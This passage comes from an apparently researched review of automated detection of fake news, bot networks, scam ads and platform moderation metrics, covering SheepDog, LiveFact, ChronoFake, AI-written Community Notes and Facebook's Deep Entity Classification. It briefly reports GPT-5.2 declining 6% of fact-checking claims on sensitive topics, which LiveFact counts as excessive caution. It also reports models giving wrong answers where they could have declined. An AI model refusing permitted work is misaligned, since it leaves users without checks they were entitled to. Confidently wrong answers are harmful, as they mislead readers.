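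The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase genuine articles. The detectors classified only 24% to 58% of these as genuine and the rest as fake. This is unsurprising, since every machine-written article in their training data had been fake. Such errors would be a serious problem for a news site whose reporters use a language model to edit their work.

Adding genuine paraphrased articles to the training data raised accuracy on such articles to between 89% and 95%. Accuracy on human-written fakes also rose, by 6 to 13 percentage points. However, the before-and-after comparison leaves out machine-written fakes, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on them fell once the detectors could no longer identify them as fake just because a machine wrote them.

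### Training against changes in style

A language model can also make fake news sound more like reputable reporting. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested 13 detectors on articles that a language model had rewritten so that genuine ones sounded like a tabloid and fake ones like a mainstream outlet. Every detector's F1 score fell, by 3 to 38 points depending on the detector and dataset.

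Differences in training data probably explain why Su and colleagues' detectors, by contrast, caught nearly all machine-written fakes. Wu and colleagues' trained detectors had learned from the original articles, so they had not learned to associate a language model's writing with falsehood.

Wu and colleagues built a detector called SheepDog to resist restyling. For each training article, a language model writes one version in a neutral or professional tone and another in a sensational or emotional tone. SheepDog then learns to give all three the same verdict by minimising

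loss = *E* + *S* + *R*

Here *E* is the error on the original article. *S* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction for the original and the prediction for each of its two rewrites, and it is zero when the predictions agree. *R* is the error in predicting which flaws, such as a lack of credible sources, a language model identified in the article.

The table compares SheepDog with RoBERTa, the language model on which it builds. LUN is a collection of reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

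| F1 | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original articles | 0.874 | 0.741 | 0.821 |
| RoBERTa, restyled articles | 0.762 | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| SheepDog, original articles | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.930 |
| SheepDog, restyled articles | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.856 |

Across four sets of restyled articles, SheepDog beat the best competing detector by an average of 2.6 points on PolitiFact, 2.8 on GossipCop and 15.7 on LUN. Its performance on the original articles did not suffer. Most of the benefit came from the rewrites, without which its F1 on the restyled LUN articles was only 0.533.

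GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the restyled test articles, which could have made the test too easy. But SheepDog still reached 0.819 on the restyled LUN articles when it used Llama 2 instead of GPT-3.5, so most of the gain doesn't depend on using the same model for both.

The reason for the much larger gain on LUN is unclear. Wu and colleagues suggest that its training and test articles come from different publishers, so learning a publisher's style doesn't help. But they also say they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

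SheepDog is an improvement against the kind of change it was trained on. However, the test articles were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to find what SheepDog itself misses. It also doesn't check facts against an outside source, so a plausible, well-written false story could still get past it, as in the altered-article test by Xiao and Mayer.

### Must the defenders lose?

The most pessimistic argument is that language models will eventually write exactly like people, which would make detection from text alone impossible. Yang and Menczer cite Sadasivan and colleagues, who make this argument, and a reply by Chakraborty and colleagues. The reply shows that detection remains possible in theory as long as human and machine writing differ at all, but requires more text as the difference shrinks.

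Let *d* be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When half of the texts are machine-written, the highest possible accuracy on a single text is (1 + *d*)/2. If *d* is 0.1, the limit is 55%, barely better than guessing. But if a detector is right 55% of the time on each tweet and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets will be right about 84% of the time, and one over 401 tweets about 98%.

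A detector's errors on one person's tweets are unlikely to be independent, because some people habitually write in a style that it misclassifies as machine-written. Analyzing more of their tweets would not correct those errors. Still, an account provides more evidence than a single tweet, and a group of accounts provides more than a single account.

Digital DNA, a group-level detection method, flags accounts that share long sequences of actions. An operator could make the accounts act less alike, but that may defeat the accounts' purpose. The Rome accounts, for example, were useful to the candidate because they all retweeted him quickly.

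The fox8 accounts' behavior as a group also revealed them. They followed one another in a dense network, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had also tweeted about AI. Yang and Menczer caution that methods based on such signals often work well in one case but don't carry over to others.

The results for the social spambots probably overstate how well group-level methods work. Cresci and colleagues labelled the bots by looking for accounts that behaved similarly, which is also what these methods look for. The test also left out the roughly half of the Rome candidate's retweeters that turned out not to be bots, and took its genuine accounts from elsewhere. The omitted accounts would have been hard to tell from the bots, since real supporters also retweet their candidate.

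Wang and colleagues later tested UnDBot, a group-based method that needs no labels, on the fox8 dataset. It was only 52% accurate because it classified nearly every account as a bot.

Defenders can also make fake accounts more expensive. Most platforms require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the vendors' daily prices in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price over a year was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

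At these prices, verifying a botnet the size of fox8 would cost about $300 with US phone numbers and $5,600 with Japanese ones. A detector can make a difference without catching every account. If a fake account earned its operator one cent a day, it would take 26 days to recover the cost of verification at the US price and 493 days at the Japanese price. If a platform removed such accounts after two months, those verified with Japanese numbers would be unprofitable, but those verified with US numbers would still make money.

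High account prices in one country deter an operator less if accounts from another country will do. On Facebook and Instagram, users often can't tell where an account was registered, and the Cambridge team found no link between prices and upcoming elections. On WhatsApp and Telegram, phone numbers reveal the country, and prices rose in the month before national elections, by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The team takes this as a sign of demand from influence operations that need local accounts. It also expects higher prices to reduce malicious activity, but price data alone can't show by how much.

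## Do language models that look up evidence avoid these failures?

Language models that look up evidence only partly avoid these failures. They compare a claim with outside sources, so they don't have to rely on a publisher's style, and in June 2026 such systems wrote more than half of the fact-checking notes shown on X. But they can't settle a claim before somebody publishes the relevant evidence. Tests can also overstate their accuracy by supplying information that a live system wouldn't have.

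### From claim to verdict

A typical system works in five steps:

1. It picks out a statement that evidence could settle, leaving aside opinions and jokes.
2. It searches the web for documents about the statement.
3. It selects the passages that bear on it.
4. A language model judges whether those passages support or contradict the statement.
5. If the evidence is insufficient, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no verdict.

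Checking claims against retrieved evidence could transfer to new events better than a style classifier does. Judging whether a passage contradicts a claim is much the same task in a pandemic as in a war, and the search supplies the facts about a new event, so nobody has to label examples and retrain the model first. It also doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the claim.

Errors in finding evidence add to errors in judging it. If the search finds adequate evidence for 80% of claims and the model judges 90% of those correctly, only 72% of all claims get a correct verdict based on adequate evidence. A test that supplies the evidence measures only how well the model judges it.

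In the video tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 was steadier than trained detectors even without a search, though the best trained detector was more accurate. GPT-4 received only each video's description and on-screen text, and was not allowed to answer "undetermined". GPT-4o, which also received still images, did worse, at about 70%. These models are old, and the test is little evidence of what a current model with a search engine could do.

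### Memory and hindsight

A model's training data may include the outcome of a story, or its search may return articles published after the claim. Facebook, for example, used to remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, but allowed them again from May 2021. A model tested on that claim today has information that was not available in 2020.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured both effects on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims with human verdicts and web evidence. To test for memory, they gave the language model Qwen3-14B 2,554 claims without any evidence, first as written and then with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. Accuracy changed little because 68% of the claims were false and the model labelled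 nearly every claim false once the details were replaced.

Hiding names also makes a claim harder for anyone to judge. To control for this, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data predate almost all of the claims. GPT-2-XL recognised more true claims with the names hidden, so the researchers attribute most of Qwen's loss to remembered outcomes. This control is weak, because GPT-2-XL was less accurate than a program that calls every claim false, and a model that can't use the names would lose little when they are hidden. Qwen may also have used ordinary background knowledge about the people and places named, which a live fact-checker could legitimately use too.

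The test for hindsight is more direct. Qwen was 75.3% accurate with no evidence, 78.2% with only the evidence that the researchers could date to before the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence in the benchmark. The last step, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding, came from two groups of claims:

- For 54% of the claims, the researchers found no evidence from before the claim, and adding the rest raised accuracy by 9.0 points.
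- For the other 46%, some earlier evidence existed, and adding the rest raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

These gains probably overstate the effect of hindsight. About 60% of the evidence had no reliable publication date, and the researchers excluded most of it from the earlier set, although some of it must have existed when the claim was made. On a second benchmark, QuanTemp++, where only 4% of the evidence was published after the claim, the extra evidence made no measurable difference.

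Other benchmarks may have larger leaks. Lu and Setiawan removed links to fact-checking sites, but they cite Glockner and colleagues, who showed that the evidence in some datasets often comes from the article that announced the verdict. Restricting a search by date doesn't reliably prevent such leaks either, because search engines' date filters still return later pages, according to El Lahib and colleagues (2026), whom Lu and Setiawan also cite.

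### LiveFact: evidence limited by date

*LiveFact* reduces both problems by using recent news and sorting the evidence by date. Its first edition covers 737 world-news events from November 2025. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about these events, and the researchers reviewed every claim. Roughly a third of the claims are real, a third fake and a third ambiguous.

The models judged each claim three times, with evidence cut off three days before the event, on the day itself, and three days after it. In one version of the test, the right answer is always the final verdict. In the other, shown below, the right answer is "ambiguous" whenever a human expert couldn't decide from the evidence so far. F1 is averaged over the three classes. The last row, calculated from the published label counts, shows the score of a program that always answers "ambiguous".

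| Model | Accuracy, 3 days before | F1, 3 days before | Accuracy, same day | Accuracy, 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.64 | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 0.54 | 79% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 0.54 | 80% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 0.34 | 67% | 69% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84% | 0.30 | 36% | 34% |

Three days before an event, 84% of the claims were undecidable. Llama gave a definite verdict on most of these, but GPT-5.2 usually classed them as undecidable. GPT-5.2's F1 score shows that it also identified some of the claims that were already decidable.

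By the day of the event, the better models were right nearly 80% of the time, and three more days of reporting added only one or two points. Evidence often takes longer to appear than this suggests, because the claims come from events that were already in the headlines. A rumour may circulate for days before any journalist looks into it. The models also did not have to search for evidence, and were given only page titles, sources and dates. Models with the full text might do better, and newer models probably would.

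The researchers tested for memorisation by replacing the names in each claim and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" became "Wannetta". They checked this method by training a model, Qwen3-30B, on the benchmark's answers. Its accuracy on evidence from three days after the event rose from 77% to almost 100%, then fell to 85% with the invented names.

The original model's accuracy also dropped, from 77% to 71%, although it came out months before the events and couldn't have memorised them. Changing names therefore lowers accuracy somewhat even without memorisation. Renaming also removed only part of the advantage of having seen the answers, since the contaminated model still scored 14 points higher than the original on the renamed claims. New claims every month, which *LiveFact* plans to provide, are a better safeguard.

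### True events in the wrong order

Checking statements one at a time can miss a false story made of true parts. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post office that opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910. An article that puts the opening after the reopening is false, yet a search will confirm that each event happened.

They built the ChronoFake dataset by generating 30,706 articles from events described on Wikipedia. About a third are fake because they put true events in the wrong order. Half of the true articles use flashbacks, so a detector can't simply flag every article that isn't in chronological order. The training and test sets don't share any source Wikipedia pages.

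Their detector, DelSA, extracts the events from an article and works out the order the article gives them. It then finds a Wikipedia sentence for each event, takes the date from it and compares the two timelines. A language model scores how well each candidate sentence fits the event, but a trained classifier makes the final decision.

DelSA was 89.2% accurate on ChronoFake. The next best method, *DRES*, was 81.9% accurate using only an article's text, and it beat two older systems that retrieve evidence. The wording of the generated fakes may therefore contain clues unrelated to the true dates.

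To test how well DelSA transfers, the researchers trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third:

| Test dataset | Always choosing the larger class | DelSA, trained on the same dataset | DelSA, trained on the other two | *DRES*, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 53% | 93.2% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| GossipCop | 67% | 86.9% | 70.5% | 66.1% |
| ChronoFake | 68% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

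DelSA lost 14 to 20 points. On ChronoFake it scored only two points higher than calling every article real would, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method remains effective there without training on such stories. The loss on PolitiFact may be understated, because PolitiFact and GossipCop both come from FakeNewsNet.

The problem may lie more in the trained classifier than in the use of evidence. The other two datasets probably contain few stories with scrambled timelines, so the classifier would have had little chance to learn what a mismatch means. Lu and Setiawan found a related weakness when they trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representation of a claim and its evidence. It scored slightly higher on AVeriTeC without the evidence (an F1 of 0.63 instead of 0.61). They compressed the representation heavily, which may have discarded the useful part, but their result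 shows that a detector can receive evidence and make little use of it.

### When should a model decline to answer?

Abstaining prevents errors but leaves more posts unchecked. On the day of the event, *LiveFact* contained 1,390 claims that the evidence showed to be fake. GPT-5.2 labelled 83.2% of them fake, 10.6% ambiguous and only 0.2% real. It gave no answer for the other 6.0%, apparently because sensitive topics triggered its safety restrictions.

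*LiveFact* counts these non-answers as excessive caution, though some seem defensible. One claim was that a US diplomat had privately demanded the release of exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 labelled this ambiguous, answering that the coverage did not clearly support it. A human fact-checker might well have given the same answer, because news coverage can rarely rule out something said in private.

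When current models can't answer a factual question correctly, they differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

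These rates may be different when a model has search results to work from. If they stayed the same, and the evidence were inadequate for 20 of every 100 posts, a model with a 59% rate would give about 12 wrong verdicts on those posts, while one with a 4% rate would give about one. A model's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so anyone choosing a model for fact-checking needs to measure this rate separately.

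### AI-written notes on X

The largest live test so far is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short corrections with sources, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let approved AI accounts write notes too, but users' ratings still decide which notes appear.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months. It received posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. One language model searched the web and X, and another decided whether to write a note. The writer declined 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes.

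X showed 13.1% of these notes and 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. But the AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so most of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes got slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18).

Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language than the human notes. Among raters who criticized a note, about equal shares called the AI and human notes incorrect, but more called the AI notes unnecessary (37% against 26%). Often the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally, so it had failed at the first step, which is to choose a claim that needs checking.

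R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. R Street did not compare notes on the same posts, so this difference may not contradict Li and Bakker's result. AI accounts write notes on posts that users have already questioned, while people also write many notes on cryptocurrency spam. About 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human ones never received enough suitable ratings for a verdict, so a note that X doesn't show is not necessarily bad.

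The most productive AI writer now belongs to X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who run the programme, report that it wrote 52% of the notes that X showed in June 2026. Its results for the largest supply of posts show how selective it is:

1. It received 682,889 posts that at least one user had questioned, for example by asking X's chatbot whether a post was true.
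2. A small model that uses a post's content, author and popularity kept 116,649 that seemed likely to earn a successful note.
3. Language models searched for evidence and drafted notes on 76,787 of these. They declined the rest because the post needed no correction or they couldn't find good enough sources.
4. Other models rejected most of the drafts, leaving 8,981 posts with a submitted note.
5. Users' ratings led X to show notes on 946 of them.

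The writer handled some of the other posts later, once more users had asked about them. But the supply of posts included only 73% of those on which human writers had written a successful note, and the filter in step 2 reduced that to 56%.

The models that reject notes mainly predict whether raters will find a note helpful. All three studies also measure success by users' ratings, without independently checking whether the notes are accurate. Agreement between people who usually disagree is good evidence that a note seems fair, but the note could still be wrong.

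Relying on a few systems adds to this risk, because a mistake in one of them could affect thousands of notes. In an early count reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown each day. According to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% in May 2026.

### Waiting for evidence

AI note writers still depend on people to establish the facts. R Street Institute found that AI-written notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes. If one of these sources has already covered a claim, the AI mostly has to find the article and summarise it, which current systems do well. If nobody has investigated the claim, a better language model can't make up for the missing evidence.

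The process is also slow enough that a false story can reach most of its audience before a note appears. In June 2026, half of the posts in the largest supply were more than three hours old when X's writer could first see them. In R Street's data, the notes that received a verdict typically took another six hours to get it, whether a person or an AI had written them.

### What does checking a post cost?

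Judging a claim costs very little if the evidence is already available. Each run of *LiveFact* cost $9.27 with GPT-5.2, or about 0.2 cents per claim. A run with Qwen3-30B cost $0.64, or about 0.015 cents per claim. Qwen3-30B was 75% accurate on the day of the event, compared with 76% for GPT-5.2.

At these prices, a large platform checking 100,000 posts a minute would spend about $300,000 a day with GPT-5.2 or $21,000 with Qwen3-30B. The real cost would be much higher, because these figures exclude searching and cover only a few hundred words of text per claim. The expense is a good reason to run a cheap filter first, as X's writer does, even though the filter misses some posts.

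Community Notes also takes volunteers' time. R Street calculated that X collected 304 ratings for every AI note it showed, compared with 908 for every human note. Miller and colleagues try to reduce the time volunteers spend by deleting notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

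## How well do platforms' own detectors work on live traffic?

Platforms can detect some kinds of abuse much better than outsiders can. One Facebook system was right about at least 97% of the live accounts it flagged, though it caught only about a quarter of the abusive accounts that other defences had missed. Platforms have a worse record on scam advertising, partly for business reasons. They mostly rely on people to decide what counts as misinformation.

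### What platforms have that researchers lack

A platform can see which devices and internet addresses an account uses, which other accounts share them, whose friend requests people reject, and how an advertiser pays. *TIES* (2020) describes a Facebook model that learns from how interactions unfold over time, and applies it to misinformation, fake accounts and risky ad payments.

Platforms also get new labels every day from user reports, appeals and their own reviewers. User reports are unreliable, according to a guide by TSPA, an association for people who work in content moderation. Users often don't know the rules, and some file false reports to harass people or to get an account suspended so they can take it over and sell it. Appeals can reveal accounts a detector wrongly flagged, but not abusive ones it missed.

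Besides removing something or leaving it alone, a platform can make a suspicious account pass a check before continuing, or show a post to fewer people until someone has reviewed it. In an example from TSPA, a platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. A platform can set a lower threshold for milder responses, because a genuine user who is wrongly flagged might lose a minute instead of an account.

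### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that Facebook had used for more than two years. It looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts, spammers and scammers that have got past simpler defences, such as limits on how quickly an account can send friend requests.

The system relies on "deep features", which describe the people and things connected to an account. It computes them as follows:

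1. It follows links from the account to its friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses, and then usually follows the links from those. To save computing time, it uses a random sample of at most 50 neighbours for each feature.
2. It collects basic facts about each of these, such as the age of a friend's account or the size of a group.
3. It summarises the facts with statistics such as averages, percentiles and the share in the most common category.

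This produces more than 20,000 features. One is the average age of a user's friends' accounts, which is useful because a spammer can't change how old other people's accounts are. If a script has registered hundreds of accounts from one internet address, the features of that address and of the other accounts will show that.

The detector does not use the account's own basic features, partly to avoid relying too heavily on any one of them. An experimental spam detector came to rely mainly on whether an account had posted a link, and it flagged almost everyone who had.

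Training has two stages, because careful labels are expensive:

1. A neural network trains on about 32 million accounts that users' reports, simple rules or known attacks had marked as abusive, and 260 million others presumed to be genuine. Reviewers who checked a sample of the approximate labels found 90% to 95% of them correct. The network learns to predict four kinds of abuse, and its last hidden layer condenses the 20,000 features into 32 numbers.
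2. A set of seven small decision trees trains on those 32 numbers, using 240,000 accounts that Facebook's reviewers had labelled by hand. Half of these were abusive.

The hand-labelled accounts would be too few to learn from 20,000 features directly, but they are enough for 32.

### The measured effect

Xu and colleagues first compared three models on 60,000 hand-labelled accounts, half of them abusive. The accounts had already passed several early checks, so the abusive ones were hard to recognise.

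| Model | ROC-AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| The account's own behaviour only | 0.81 | never reached 95% precision |
| Deep features, one training stage | 0.89 | 22% |
| Deep features, two training stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The second stage barely changed the ROC-AUC but more than doubled recall at a threshold Facebook might use. The 95% precision, however, depends on the high share of abusive accounts in the test. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be only about 51% if 5.2% of accounts were abusive, roughly the researchers' estimate for the live platform without this system.

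Facebook's reviewers labelled random samples of the accounts the system flagged on live traffic. Over a month, the three-day average precision never fell below 97%, so the live threshold was probably stricter.

To find out what the system missed, reviewers also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day and found that 3.8% were abusive on average. Adding the accounts that only this system had caught gave the estimate of 5.2%, so the system reduced the number of abusive accounts by about 27%. The reduction may be somewhat overstated, because a spammer who replaces each banned account could add several accounts to the count while running only one at a time.

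If these figures are accurate, the false-positive rate is about 1 in 2,200. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag nearly 900,000 accounts on a network of two billion. Their owners can ask for a human review or complete a check to prove that the account is genuine.

The daily random sample may be Facebook's greatest advantage over outside researchers. Each sample would contain about 760 abusive accounts that every detector had missed, and reviewers would never see these accounts if they checked only flagged ones.

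Recall also depends on which accounts the test includes, so a platform could truthfully publish different figures for the same detector. On a random sample that included accounts other systems had already caught, the detector's recall was 98% at 95% precision, compared with 50% on the harder accounts.

Before this system, attackers had sometimes adapted to a new detector within hours. Facebook had no such reports afterwards, and the system's effect stayed stable during the month of measurement. This is encouraging, but a month is short, nearly all the researchers worked for Facebook, and nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

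### Scam advertisements at Meta

A good detector doesn't stop fraud if the company chooses not to act on its scores. Horwitz (2025) used internal documents to investigate Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for Reuters. In late 2024, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. It projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

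Meta's systems had flagged many of these advertisers as suspicious. But the company banned an advertiser only if the systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold higher ad prices to make scams less profitable.

A simple calculation shows what such a threshold implies. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is fraudulent, *H* the harm from letting a fraudulent advertiser continue, and *C* the cost of banning an honest one. A ban is worthwhile if

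*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

A threshold of 95% makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser (*C*) is 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue (*H*). If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. If the scores are well calibrated, nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudulent, and under this policy all of them could keep advertising.

The weights depend on whose losses count. Users bear most of the harm from a scam, while Meta loses revenue from any ban, whether or not it is justified. Other documents suggest that revenue did affect enforcement:

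- In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. This limit included losses from honest ads blocked by mistake.
- Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes.
- An anti-fraud team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

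Meta disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the 0.15% was not a hard limit and the Chinese team was always meant to be temporary. He also said that charging suspicious advertisers more had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. User reports of scam ads, he said, had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

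A fall in user reports is weak evidence that scams have fallen, because people may stop reporting if the platform doesn't act. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

A platform's written rules also limit what its detector can achieve, because even a perfect detector of rule violations would leave up scams that the rules don't cover. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The others included offers of 80% off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets.

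Checking advertisers' identities avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require judging each ad. In Meta's tests, it reduced scam ads by up to 29% where it was compulsory, though many of the blocked ads then ran in other countries. Meta estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. Stone called verification one tool among many.

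Detection seems to be improving. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), new language models outperformed both the company's existing automation and its human reviewers in one test of spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common scam tactic. Meta gave no precision or recall for this test.

### Why a high "proactive rate" says little

Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) puts the same rate for fake accounts at 99.9%. Both percentages cover only what Meta removed, so they don't measure recall.

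A platform can raise its proactive rate by ignoring users' reports. Suppose it finds and removes 900 scam ads by itself, and users correctly report another 1,000. If it acts on every report, its proactive rate is 47%. If it acts on only 40 of them, the rate rises to 96%, although 960 reported scams stay up.

### Fake reviews

Fake reviews raise similar problems for shops and review sites, which can seldom tell from the text whether the writer has used the product. But they may know whether the account bought it, which device the review came from and what else the account has reviewed. A purchase doesn't prove the review is honest, because a seller can privately refund buyers who praise the product. In that case, connections between accounts may be more informative, for example if 50 accounts have all reviewed the same ten unrelated products.

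Paid reviews are also hard to label because they can look exactly like honest ones forever, whereas a spam account eventually has to send spam. A site can confirm some cases by finding the offers of payment, but these will mostly involve careless sellers, so a detector's recall may be different on the rest.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission). Since July 2025 they have had to use a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025.

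Such reports used to omit recall, but all eight platforms in the study now publish it. The figures combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how well a platform detects fraud or misinformation.

If accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same test, they also reveal what share of the test items broke the rules:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

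The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
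| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | over 99.9% | about 59% |

The platforms evidently tested their systems on very different material. Far fewer than 96% of the videos on TikTok break its rules, so TikTok probably used videos that its systems or users had already flagged. Its recall of 93.8% would then be weak evidence of how well its systems catch violations that nobody had noticed.

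YouTube's very low recall of 0.15% might be the result of a test on more ordinary content, or an error. Accuracy means little here, because a program that flagged nothing would also have been about 98.9% accurate on YouTube's test.

Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from a single test, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88%. They may be averages over countries. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all gave results by country, although the rules ask for results by language.

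Trujillo and colleagues also found that the reports often don't match a public database to which platforms must submit each moderation decision. YouTube reported making about 30 million decisions on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding ads, but the database contained only 170,000. X marked almost none of its decisions in the database as automated, although it appeared to make them almost instantly.

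Facebook reports 96% precision for its automated systems in the EU, while Meta puts its worldwide "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% in mid-2026. The figures don't conflict, because they measure different things.

The reports matter more as platforms automate more of their decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). It had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

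### Are successful appeals a better measure?

People in the EU can also appeal a platform's decision to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That figure covers only the cases the body decided, so it isn't the platforms' overall error rate.

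Users are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 people appeal, 15 of them with good reason. A perfect appeals body would overturn 75% of the decisions it reviewed, although only 10% of all removals were wrong.

Some of the overturned decisions may not have been errors, because the centre also rules for the user if the platform fails to send it the content. Others may have been mistaken decisions to leave harmful content up, since the centre accepts complaints about those too (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026).

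A low number of appeals doesn't necessarily mean few mistakes either, because appealing may be difficult. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging its decisions does not comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

### How platforms handle misinformation

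In October 2023, Twitter's former head of trust and safety wrote that nobody had an automated misinformation detector that worked in general, as Xiao and Mayer note.

According to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey from Meta's perspective, Facebook's software handled most kinds of violation by removing near-certain cases at once and sending others to paid reviewers. It sent suspected misinformation to independent fact-checkers, because social media companies did not want to decide what was true. While a post awaited their review, Facebook could show it to fewer people.

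There are far fewer fact-checkers than ordinary reviewers, and each fact-check takes longer, so a platform has to choose which posts fact-checkers see first. It could reasonably rank posts by multiplying the probability that each is false by the number of views it is likely to get. A post with a 90% chance of being false and 1,000 expected views would score 900. One with a 30% chance and 100,000 expected views would score 30,000, so it should be checked first even though it is probably true. The platform could also give more weight to claims that might cause physical harm.

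Low precision does little harm in a ranking like this, but a detector with poor recall will still leave many false posts out of the queue.

Claim matching lets one fact-check cover multiple posts. Many false posts are copies or slight variations of something fact-checkers have already debunked. Facebook's software searched for such posts and automatically applied the existing fact-check to identical copies. The software only has to detect whether two posts make the same claim, which is much easier than determining whether the claim is true.

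Near-copies need more care because a post that quotes a false claim to reject it may look very similar to one that asserts it, and changing one word can make a false statement true. Matching also spreads a fact-checker's mistakes to every copy, and it can't help with a claim that nobody has checked.

### From fact-checkers to user notes

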